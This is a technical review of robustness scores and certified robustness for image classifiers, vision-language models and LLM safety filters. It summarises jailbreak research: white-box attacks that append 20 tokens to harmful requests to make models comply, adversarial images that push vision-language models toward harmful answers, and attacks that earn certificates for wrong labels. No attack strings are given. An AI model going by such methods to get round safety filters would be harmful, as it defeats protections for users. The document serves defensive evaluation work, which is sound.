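### Does susceptibility grow with depth?

Kent's main finding is that susceptibility grows significantly with depth, which he says has safety implications for the design of production networks. He trained five ResNets and 24 simpler convolutional networks on Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. The table gives Ψ for some of the simpler networks. The untrained ones received random noise as input.

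| Layers | Untrained, 32 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

In the trained networks, Ψ is about five times as high at 32 layers as at 2, but it is lower at 64 layers than at 32 for three of the four widths Kent tested. Width has little effect on Ψ.

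The ResNets give the claim much weaker support. Ψ is 781 for ResNet18 and 847 for ResNet152, which has more than eight times as many layers. If perturbations had kept growing by 44% per layer, ResNet152 would have amplified them by a factor of about 10²⁴. Unlike the simpler networks, ResNets have connections that add each block's input to its output. Transformers have them too, so the ResNet result is more relevant to production systems, and it gives little reason to avoid deep models.

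Kent also found a strong correlation (−0.911) between Ψ and accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.01. However, both figures come from the same five-step attack, and Kent leaves other attack methods to future work.

One advantage of the ratio is that it works without classes. A network that estimates a distance or generates an image has no label to preserve, but its output can still change too much. Kent argues that a certified radius can mislead even for classifiers. Suppose an attack moves one model's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and another's from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. The second model changes its label, although its probabilities moved only a third as far. Kent would call the second model more robust, but the first is safer on this input for a system that acts only on the label.

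### CLEVER and masked gradients

For each image and each wrong class, Weng and colleagues compute the CLEVER score in four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each point, and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper limit as the Lipschitz constant.
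4. Divide the margin by this constant and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on a theorem from extreme value statistics. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples converges to a distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. Statistical tests showed that this family fit well for nearly all images. But the method takes a lot of computation, with 512,000 gradients for one image and one wrong class. Randomised smoothing needs fewer runs of the model and no gradients, and it gives a proof, though only for the majority vote.

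Goodfellow objected that CLEVER misses a fragile network's gradients when the input is rounded. Rounding creates jumps, and CLEVER requires a function without them, so he also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Even then, narrowing the ramps makes the chance that any sample lands on one arbitrarily small. He added that a computer's limited precision can turn small gradients into zeros even in an ordinary network. The user gets no warning when this happens and can't tell a robust model from a failed estimate.

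In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Because rounding barely changes an image, designers can treat the rounding step as if it did nothing when they compute gradients. They also work with the logits, the raw class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, which avoids the regions where softmax is nearly flat.

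This was tested on DenseNet-121 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The average score against the second most likely class was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with each colour first reduced to eight levels, and 0.115 with JPEG compression applied first. Both of these steps mask the gradients, but they no longer raised the score.

The reply deals with the rounding example but not the silent failures, because the designer has to know which step masks the gradients and be able to replace it. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work when both conditions hold. The reply also assumes that the standard gradient calculation doesn't fail, which is hard to check in a large network.

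### Jacobian and Fisher scores

Other scores are based on the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input value. For very small input changes, its spectral norm is the largest l2 change in the outputs per unit of l2 change in the input.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, combine the Jacobian with the network's confidence. If p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to class y, the Fisher information matrix is

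F(x) = Σ p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ,

summed over all classes. It is equal to JᵀBJ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and B = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the probabilities. For a small perturbation δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities have moved. The largest eigenvalue of F, written ‖F‖₂, describes the most harmful direction. Zhang and colleagues average it over a set of images in two ways:

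- R_norm is the average of ‖F‖₂, so a lower value should mean a more robust model.
- R_spec is the average of 1/‖F‖₂, so a higher value should mean a more robust model.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, F has about 23 billion entries. But its rank is at most K, the number of classes, and a K by K matrix has the same largest eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues compute that eigenvalue either exactly, by repeated multiplication, or by random sampling. For models whose gradients are unavailable, they estimate the gradients from the probabilities at pairs of nearby inputs.

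They report a strong correlation between the score and vulnerability to attack. The next table gives their comparison of four CIFAR-10 networks after adversarial training. The figures are the success rates, in per cent, of two standard attacks, CW and PGD.

| Network | CW | PGD | R_norm | R_spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.55 | 94.81 | 2.18 | 5.16 |
| ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | 39.39 | 96.97 | 0.61 | 77.36 |
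| ResNet18 | 22.97 | 89.19 | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| VGG16 | 14.29 | 55.95 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

R_spec ranks the four networks in the same order as the CW attack, a rank correlation of 1. For R_norm, the rank correlation is 0.8 with CW and 0.4 with PGD. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they trained the networks against CW, but a real attacker can use either. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 in their appendix are between R_spec and a measure based on gradient size, not attack success.

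### Does any of these scores bound anything?

Each susceptibility ratio is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in the norm that Kent uses. A certificate needs an upper bound, so the ratio can show that a model is fragile but cannot prove that it is robust.

Kent nevertheless uses Ψ to estimate a certified radius. In his example, a network gives five classes the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. The nearest tie, where the top two classes both score 1.35, is a root-mean-square distance of 0.474 from these scores. With Ψ = 25, the estimated radius is 0.474/25, or 0.019. This is the Lipschitz-margin formula with an average in place of the maximum.

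Kent acknowledges that the result substantially overestimates the certified radius, but argues that the model is very probably safe within the estimated radius. An average can't establish that. If 99 inputs have a ratio of 10 and one has a ratio of 10,000, the geometric mean is 10.7, so the estimated radius for the fragile input could be more than 900 times too large.

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but attacks have shown that many of its estimates are too high. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which the CW attack succeeded. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the CLEVER score was larger than the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the figure was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small on Inception-v3. On one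 of their simple CIFAR-10 networks, however, the average score against the second most likely class was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262.

The Fisher score describes only very small perturbations around each image. Zhang and colleagues derive an inequality that connects it to the certified radius of randomised smoothing, but the inequality gives only an upper bound on the radius, so it can't certify any distance. The bound also rises with ‖F‖₂, so it allows more sensitive networks to have larger radii.

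A score can have a statistical guarantee if it measures average behaviour rather than the worst case. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) repeatedly add Gaussian noise to a test set and report a level that the mean squared error stays below in 95% of trials. The method is useful for studying noisy sensors and needs only the model's outputs. They tested it on small networks with 1 to 784 inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberately chosen perturbations, which at 150,528 inputs can have hundreds of times the effect of random noise of the same length.

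### Multiplying the logits by 10

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10 changes none of its decisions, so it should not change a robustness score. Suppose a two-class network is roughly linear near two images, A and B. The gradient of the margin has length 4 at both images, and the margin is 2 at A and 0.1 at B. The distance to a changed prediction is therefore 0.5 from A and 0.025 from B. With two classes, ‖F‖₂ is p(1 − p) times the squared length of this gradient, where p is the probability of the predicted class.

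| Quantity | Original logits | Logits times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a changed prediction, A and B | 0.5 and 0.025 | 0.5 and 0.025 |
| Margin divided by gradient length, A and B | 0.5 and 0.025 | 0.5 and 0.025 |
| Gradient length | 4 | 40 |
| ‖F‖₂ at image A | 1.68 | 0.0000033 |
| ‖F‖₂ at image B | 3.99 | 315 |
| R_norm | 2.8 | 157 |
| R_spec | 0.42 | 152,000 |

After the multiplication, the network looks 55 times more sensitive according to R_norm and about 360,000 times more robust according to R_spec, although its decisions are unchanged. The scores change because F depends on confidence. At image A, p rises from 0.88 to almost exactly 1, which makes p(1 − p) tiny. At image B, p rises only from 0.52 to 0.73, so the hundredfold increase in the squared gradient outweighs the fall in p(1 − p).

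Real measurements show signs of the same problem. VGG16 had an R_norm of 0.09, so its R_spec would be about 11 if every image had the same ‖F‖₂. The reported R_spec is 97,685.6, which means that images with extremely confident predictions dominate the average. R_spec is also unstable. For ResNet18 trained against CW on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report an R_spec of 124.61 in one comparison and 186.46 in another, while the R_norm values are close, at 0.77 and 0.82.

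The susceptibility ratio fails this test, as the plain gradient does, because the same perturbation changes the output ten times as much. Larger logits may explain part of the enormous rise in Ψ after training, though Kent also switched the inputs from noise to photographs. Kent's estimated radius and the CLEVER score pass the test because both divide a margin by a sensitivity, so the factor of 10 cancels.

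### What sampling can miss

An evaluator can miss the worst case by testing the wrong directions or testing in the wrong places. Random directions are almost useless in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space. For a matrix with ten classes, the largest value they found was 99.83% below the true eigenvalue.

Sampling from the smaller K by K matrix reduced the shortfall to 13.91% with ten classes, but it was still 73.85% with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet. Once the gradients were available, exact calculation for 1,000 classes took 0.26 seconds, so an evaluator who has them has little reason to sample. This shortcut requires gradients. For ResNet18, the score without gradients was 0.0056 on medical images and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.95 and 0.73 with gradients. Medical images score higher either way, but the difference is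 less than twofold without gradients and about eightfold with them.

CLEVER computes the full gradient at every sampled point, so it doesn't miss the steepest direction there, but nearly all the points are far from the image. It samples at random from a ball of radius 5 in 150,528 dimensions. Only a fraction 2^(−150,528) of the ball's volume lies within half the radius, so practically every point is almost exactly 5 away from the image. Attacks on ResNet-50 found errors at average l2 distances of 0.21 to 0.77. CLEVER therefore estimates the steepness from points several times farther away than known errors and would miss a steep spot close to the image.

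The exact Fisher score finds the worst direction at the image itself but uses no information about any other point. If the network is flat at the image and steep a short distance away, the score will be good even though the network is fragile. Kent's attack moves away from the image, but its five gradient steps may not find the largest change, so a stronger attack might give higher ratios.

### Can a score rank different models?

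As with the enlarged digits, a classifier for 56 by 56 images can handle 224 by 224 ones with the same tolerance per value if it first averages each 4 by 4 block. The scores of the combined classifier nevertheless change in different ways:

- The l2 distance to a changed prediction becomes four times as large, and so would a perfect CLEVER score in that norm.
- The spectral norm of the Jacobian falls to a quarter.
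- ‖F‖₂ falls to a sixteenth.
- The susceptibility ratio stays the same, because its root-mean-square sizes measure the typical change per value.

Each figure is correct for its own definition, but a ranking that includes both classifiers depends on which definition the evaluator picks. The numbers of inputs and outputs also distort the susceptibility ratio Ψ, which is √(d/K) times the ratio of l2 lengths for a model with d inputs and K outputs. If two models have equal l2 sensitivity and the same number of outputs, the one for 224 by 224 images has four times the Ψ of the one for 56 by 56 images. Adding 303 outputs that never change to a network with 101 classes would halve its Ψ.

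Comparisons across architectures are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues derive upper bounds on the Jacobian for four architectures and conclude that robustness tends to increase in the order DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18, ViT-B-16. Their CIFAR-10 measurements do not establish this order. Among the adversarially trained networks in the table above, VGG16 was the most robust by both Fisher scores and under both attacks. In another appendix comparison, it had the lowest R_spec of the four, 1.04 against 11.44 for ViT-B-16. They attribute departures from the theoretical order to trained weights, data and approximation errors. Upper bounds on sensitivity can't establish a ranking of trained networks because they don't determine how sensitive each network is.

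R_norm can also be misleading when comparing the same architecture across datasets. For ResNet18, it was 5.95 on chest X-rays, 1.11 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, which implies that the X-ray classifier is by far the most fragile. But the CW attack succeeded least often on the X-rays, at 37%, compared with 95% on ImageNet and 62% on CIFAR-100. R_spec gave the same order as the attack in this case.

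The largest network in these tests was VGG16, with about 138 million parameters, so Kent's claim that Ψ makes it easy to approximate certified radii for "extremely large models" goes well beyond his experiments. Zhang and colleagues note that estimating F for language models with billions of parameters still takes a lot of computation, and that models that generate text or images would need a different formula.

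### Comparing versions and finding fragile inputs

Scores are most useful when nearly everything else stays fixed. Weng and colleagues applied two defences to the same small network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the average l2 CLEVER score with the average distance of the CW attack. The score and the attack distance moved in the same direction in three of the four cases. On CIFAR-10, for example, one defence raised the score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the attack distance from 0.195 to 0.285. In the fourth case, on MNIST, the score rose from 0.721 to 0.833 while the attack distance fell from 1.500 to 1.337.

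Even when a sensitivity score changes in the right direction, it can exaggerate how much a model has improved. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 against the CW attack on CIFAR-10, R_norm fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of CW fell from 94% to 30%. A team that checked only these two measures would have reported a large gain in robustness, although PGD still succeeded on 87% of the images.

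A score can also help find fragile inputs within one model, but the choice of score matters. A third image, C, has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, so it is 0.5 from a changed prediction, like image A. With the original logits, ‖F‖₂ is 0.79 at C and 1.68 at A, so A looks more fragile. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the order reverses, and ‖F‖₂ is more than 5,000 times as large at C as at A. Dividing the margin by the gradient length gives 0.5 for both images at either scale and takes far less computation.

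The evaluator can then attack the inputs with the smallest estimated distances, which often takes less time than computing a more elaborate score. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, R_norm took 2.8 times as long as the CW attack on the same number of images. An input may still be fragile even if the attack fails, so it needs a certificate.

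## Can language and multimodal models be certified?

A certificate can guarantee how a classifier will sort a language model's output, for example as harmful or harmless, but not the output itself. For changes to an accompanying image, with the text held fixed, the guarantees are about as large as those for image classifiers. When an attacker may change the text, the proven limits are small. They average about two tokens anywhere in a short request, or six tokens added at its end. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.)

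### Distance and meaning in text

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly, as they could a pixel. The natural distance between two texts is therefore the number of edits, counted as tokens replaced or added. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and one could add noise to those numbers, but a radius in that space does not translate directly into a number of edits.

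All images in a small l2 ball look alike to a person, but a single edit can change what a text means. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" in "how to make a bomb" makes the request harmless. Any detector that classifies both requests correctly changes its answer after one edit, so its certified radius for the first request must be zero.

A second difficulty is that smoothing counts votes for labels, while a language model outputs free-form text. A model can refuse the same request in thousands of different wordings, and if each wording is its own class, the votes are spread across too many classes for any to win. Counting the refusals together requires a test of whether two answers mean the same thing, and no agreed formal test exists.

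### Sorting outputs with an oracle

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add an oracle, a second model that sorts each answer into one of a few classes. Their method certifies a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text:

1. Keep the prompt fixed and make many copies of the image with Gaussian noise.
2. Run the model once on each copy.
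3. Let the oracle assign each answer to a class.
4. Count the votes and compute an l2 radius for the image with the usual smoothing formula.

The model and the oracle together form an ordinary classifier, so the proof needs no change. What the oracle has to do depends on the task:

- For content moderation, it labels each answer harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as opening the gripper or raising the arm, it only has to correct typing errors.
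- For open questions, it compares each answer with the earlier ones and groups those with the same meaning.

Grouping answers by meaning is the least secure of these. The oracle may match answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The groups then depend on the order the answers arrive in, but the smoothing proof assumes fixed classes.

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, as the oracle. The prompts asked for harmful content, and earlier researchers had altered images to make models comply with them. A certificate here means that most answers remain harmless for every image perturbation within the radius. One prompt received no certificate because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy images even without an attack.

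A set of answers can be mostly harmless and still include many harmful ones. In the earlier smoothing example, the winning label was guaranteed only 61% of the vote under a perturbation well within the certified radius. If that label is "harmless" and the system returns a single sampled answer, up to 39% of attempts could succeed, and an attacker can ask again. To prevent this, the operator has to run the whole vote and return an answer from the winning class.

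### What one certificate costs

Smoothing usually takes about 100,000 model runs per input. Seferis, in *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*, reports that two to three orders of magnitude fewer are enough, without much effect on the certified radius. According to the later analysis by Seferis and colleagues, n runs give on average about

1 − 1.64z/√n

of the radius that unlimited runs would give, where z is 3.29 at 99.9% confidence.

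The table applies this formula to a 1,000-token input, assuming a price of $4 per million input tokens. The last column gives the loss when all votes agree, calculated from the exact sampling limit for smoothing. Both percentages are relative to 100,000 runs.

| Model runs | Cost of the input tokens | Average radius | Radius when all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.40 | 47% | 39% |
| 1,000 | $4 | 84% | 65% |
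| 2,000 | $8 | 89% | 71% |
| 10,000 | $40 | 96% | 84% |
| 100,000 | $400 | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the number of runs by a factor of 100 reduces the average radius modestly, but cutting it by a factor of 1,000 reduces the radius by more than half. The reduction is greatest for the inputs on which the model is most consistent, which also have the largest radii. The measurements on LLaVA agree with the formula. The average radius with 100 runs was about half that with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower.

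Generating the answers and running the oracle add to the computation. Time is less of a problem because the noisy copies can run in parallel. On four A100 GPUs, any number of answers up to about 50 took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38 seconds.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

Even with a poor oracle, the certificate is valid for the combined system, because the majority label will not change within the radius. That label may still be incorrect.

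Seferis and colleagues assume that the oracle errs at the same rate ε in both directions. If a share p of the answers is truly harmless, the oracle labels a share

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

as harmless. Solving for p gives (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For example, q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 give p = 0.875. Errors of this kind pull the vote towards one half, so as long as ε is below one half and q above it, the true share is at least as high as the observed one. They conclude that the radius needs no correction, even if ε is unknown.

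This conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose the oracle labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless but never mislabels a harmless one. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, it labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% as harmless. With enough samples, the method would certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful, even though the oracle mislabels only 12% of all answers.

An operator who knows an upper limit a on the share of harmful answers that the oracle misses can correct for them, because the true harmless share is at least (q − a)/(1 − a). With q = 0.99 and a = 0.2, this bound is 0.9875, and at σ = 0.5 the radius falls only from 1.16 to 1.12.

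The difficulty is knowing a for a particular prompt. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so an oracle that misjudges one is likely to misjudge most of them. An oracle with a 1% error rate on a benchmark can have an error rate near 100% on a particular prompt, in which case the vote provides no information about harm. The certificate is most convincing for robot commands, where the classes are explicit and anyone can check the oracle's judgments.

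### Attacks and certificates for text

Seferis and colleagues leave robustness to prompt changes for future work. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack to obtain an upper bound on this robustness and a certificate to obtain a lower bound.

Their attack adds 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and searches for a combination that makes the model comply. It is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence. They tested four deterministic defences, such as filtering out unnatural text or reminding the model to behave responsibly, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Robustness was 0% for eleven of the twelve pairs of model and defence, and 2% for the other.

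The same defences resisted 98% to 100% of attempts with the same attack on Llama-3-8B when the attacker did not know about them. Chen and colleagues still consider them the most practical defences available, because real attackers rarely have full access.

Three smoothing defences, which randomly change tokens or characters before the model reads them, kept 62% to 88% robustness under the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues believe these figures are far too high because the randomness disrupts the attack's search. They point out that 20 tokens are enough to add an instruction not to answer the request, which should change even a perfect detector's verdict.

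For the lower bound, they certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to label requests safe or unsafe. The simplest version of their smoothing replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability β. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a noisy copy of the altered request can match a noisy copy of the original only when the masks hide all d changes. This happens with probability β^d. If the detector flags a share p of the original's noisy copies, it is therefore certain to flag only

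p − (1 − β^d)

of the altered request's copies. At β = 0.1 and d = 2, that is at most 1%, even for a detector that flags every copy of the original.

A majority vote could not certify even one edit at this level of noise. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a request if the detector classifies more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies as unsafe. They use this threshold because if none of 100,000 noisy copies of an ordinary request triggers the detector, the true detection rate for that request is at most 0.0046% with 99% confidence.

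Even with this threshold, the detector has to flag nearly all of the copies to certify any edits. At β = 0.1, flagging 90% of the copies certifies no edits, 99% certifies one, 99.9% two and 99.99% three. With Gaussian noise on images, by contrast, a 60% majority is enough to certify a positive radius.

On AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests, the average certificate for GPT-4o covers 2.02 replaced tokens, with random tokens in place of masks. Chen and colleagues estimate that no method could certify more than about 2.12 edits there, because further edits would change what a request means. When they repeated each request five times, this limit rose to 14.6, but the best certificate for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.84.

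For tokens added at the end, the average is 6.41 at β = 0.25, less than a third of the 20 that the attack used. (The abstract gives this figure for GPT-4o, but the results table gives it for Llama-3-8B.) The average rises to 11.47 at β = 0.5 and is unlimited at β = 1, because the noise then erases the whole ending and the detector uses only the opening. As a result, the detector also ignores endings that legitimately change the meaning.

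The certificates also take far more computation than those for images. Chen and colleagues used a million runs per request, which would cost $4,000 for 1,000 tokens at the price above. They argue that only developers have to pay this and that users need a single run. However, the certificate guarantees only that slightly more than 0.0046% of an altered request's copies, or about one in 22,000, will look unsafe. At that rate, a single run would almost certainly miss the unsafe copies. Finding at least one with 99% probability would take about 100,000 runs, or $400 per request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the low threshold limits practical use.

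The proofs do not cover insertions or deletions within the request, or long natural-language prompts written by people. Smoothing can make a model less safe against such prompts. In one test of a prompt-based attack on Vicuna-7B, 66% of attempts failed without a defence, but only 16% failed with random replacement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the step that restores the noisy text had rephrased harmful requests to make them less obvious.

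### Changing the text and the image together

Some content is harmful only in combination, such as an innocent photograph and an innocent caption that together make a hateful joke. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness when both change, because each holds only if the other input stays the same. An image perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the vote barely above the threshold, and changing a single token can then push it below.

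In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026), Delattre, Wu and colleagues derive a joint certificate for changes to the image and the text. They add Gaussian noise to the image and random replacements to the text. As in ordinary smoothing, the worst possible filter flags the noisy copies that are least likely under the attacked input. Text alone produces many ties in this ranking, which complicates the calculation, but the continuous image noise breaks them, so a single threshold describes the worst case exactly.

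The calculation is simplest with masks. If the attacker changes d tokens, the worst filter first spends its "unsafe" votes on the copies in which at least one change is visible, since the attacked input cannot produce them. Among the remaining copies, a share β^d of the total, it flags the fraction

p′ = (p − 1 + β^d)/β^d.

An image perturbation of length r then reduces the guaranteed share of "unsafe" votes to β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p′) − r/σ). The table shows the trade-off for p = 0.99, β = 0.25, σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.0046%.

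| Changed tokens | Certified image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | none |

Random replacement certifies at least as much as masking for the same p. Delattre and colleagues used it in their main tests and applied it to LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads an image, a text and a written policy. From a collection of hateful memes, they built 400 examples that the filter flagged only when it saw the image and the text together. The averages below are for an attacker who adds tokens at the end of the text, and they cover the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate.

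| Method | Added tokens | Image radius |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing | 0 | 3.99 |
| Text smoothing | 3.26 | 0 |
| Joint smoothing, one added token | 1 | 3.76 |
| Joint smoothing, largest certified number | 3.07 | 3.21 |

Delattre and colleagues report an image radius of 3.76 and a text radius of 3.07 tokens for the joint method, but the two figures do not apply at the same time. At the full 3.07 tokens, the image radius is 3.21. If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text smoothing alone. They explain this by noting that changing one or two tokens in an unsafe prompt is often enough to alter the filter's decision.

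These image radii are much larger than those for ImageNet classifiers, mostly because of the threshold. At σ = 1, an image gets a radius of 3.91 even if the filter flags only half of its noisy copies, whereas a majority vote would give it a radius of zero.

The low threshold is defensible only if the filter almost never flags noisy copies of harmless inputs. Delattre and colleagues took the threshold of 0.0046% from Chen and colleagues, who used it at β = 0.1 but chose one ten times as high at β = 0.25. The joint method keeps the lower threshold at β = 0.25 and uses a different filter, so an operator would have to measure the false alarm rate again. This takes more runs than the certificate itself, because even if none of 10,000 copies triggers the filter, the true rate could still be as high as 0.046%.

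With those 10,000 runs, one input takes about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image smoothing alone. A faster variant takes 44 seconds but reduces the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55. The method also targets only examples that are harmful solely in combination, which made up 7.5% of MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 examples.

Certificates can also cover semantic changes, rather than a number of edits or an l2 distance. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, another ICML paper, uses text prompts to define gradual changes in an object's shape, size or style and certifies predictions against them. Such changes are closer to the variation in real camera images, but the guarantee's relevance depends on how well the model links the words to the visual change.

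### Prompt-sensitivity scores

When computing a certificate is impractical, evaluators often measure prompt sensitivity instead. They run a benchmark several times, writing the same task differently each time, for example with different spacing, capitalization or wording. The simplest score is the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest. If four versions give 71%, 68%, 74% and 52%, the spread is 22 percentage points.

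Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing only the format of prompts with a few worked examples shifted Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models and more examples did not remove the effect.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks accept only an exact form of the answer, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and ignore its written reply. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with either of two prompts. With one prompt it always gives the letter of the option, but with the other it writes out the option's text in half of its correct answers. A program that accepts only the letter reports 80% and 40%, although the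 model chose the same options. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, the results varied much less between prompts, and the ranking of models became more consistent.

Like the oracle in a certificate, the judge can hide real differences between answers if it is too lenient. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of its decisions by hand, separately for each prompt version.

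Even with perfect scoring, the spread in accuracy across prompts reveals little about individual questions. Two prompts can both give 80% accuracy while up to 40% of the questions change between right and wrong, because gains and losses cancel. Counting the questions whose result changes avoids this problem. Neither measure bounds the worst case, because an untested prompt may cause more errors than any tested one.

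## What can still go wrong when an input is certified?

A valid certificate guarantees only that every input within the certified radius receives the same label. That label may be wrong, and an attacker may already have altered the input by more than the radius. Harmful changes can also fall within the radius, and harmless ones outside it. The certificate can even be false because of a bug or rounding error in the software that issued it. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen et al., 2025) argues that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security", especially for users who don't know the technical details. This criticism is fair when people treat a certificate as proof that a label can be trusted, but too harsh when they use it only to bound the effect of small changes.

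### A change of class is not the same as an error

Certification methods don't check whether a prediction is correct, so even a classifier that always gives the same answer gets certificates. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same class a score of 0.75 for every input. If that score is treated as a share of the vote, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.67σ.

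A classifier that gives every input the same answer has low certified accuracy on ImageNet, where that answer is right for one image in 1,000, but high certified accuracy when most inputs belong to the class it predicts. If 1% of medical scans show a tumour, a model that always answers "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 99% at every radius. An evaluator would notice the problem only by calculating certified accuracy separately for each class.

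In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, the model misclassified a fifth of the certified photographs even without an attack. An operator would not notice these errors, because in operation nobody has the correct labels and the operator sees only whether an input is certified.

### Certificates for wrong predictions

An attacker can also aim for a wrong label that comes with a certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes large but visually subtle changes to an image. In one example, a smoothed classifier certified an ImageNet photograph at a radius of 0.13, then mislabelled the altered version and certified the wrong label at a radius of 0.24.

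Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether much smaller changes would be enough. They tested three defences, all based on randomised smoothing:

- a single ResNet-50
- an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks with consistency training
- DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large vision transformer

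The experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs for each defence and noise level, all of which the model had classified correctly and certified. The attacker knew everything about the model and could make changes with an l2 norm of 2 to 10. The table compares some of the resulting success rates with those of the Shadow Attack at σ = 0.25.

| Defence | Attacker's goal | Vo and colleagues | Shadow Attack |
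|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Any wrong label | about 100% | about 40% |
| Ensemble | One chosen label | over 80% | just over 20% |
| DensePure | Any wrong label | 30–100%, depending on length | 30–65% |

The rates for a chosen label are more reliable, because an attempt counted only if the model certified that label. For "any wrong label", the appendix counts every image that the model no longer certified under its original label. This may include images on which the model abstained, so the share with a certified wrong label could be lower than the reported rate. Abstentions were common in some settings. For example, when the attack aimed for a chosen label on the single ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, changes of length 2 made the model abstain on 84% of the images.

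Success also depends heavily on the size of the change. In a smaller test on 20 images, using the ensemble with σ = 0.5, changes of length 2 never produced the chosen label, while changes of length 10 did so for 30% of the images.

A large certified radius is not evidence that an input is genuine, because false labels can have large radii too. A change of length 4 to one photograph raised its certified radius from 0.40 under the correct label to 1.23 under a wrong one. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 votes per certificate, and 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5. If they used that noise level, every vote went to the wrong label.

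It is less clear how visible the changes are. Vo and colleagues showed people pairs of altered images, one from their new attack and one from an older attack, and people picked the new attack's image as the more natural in 58% to 74% of choices. The comparison did not include the unaltered photographs, so it shows that the new attack is less conspicuous than the old one but does not show that people would miss the changes.

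Both teams point out that none of these results contradicts a certificate. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, because an input in both would need two labels. An attacker therefore has to move an image with a radius of 0.40 by at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 to turn it into a mislabelled one with a radius of 1.23. The change of length 4 was well above this minimum.

Certificates may help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used them to guide an attack that found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks.

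### What a certificate guarantees about an altered input

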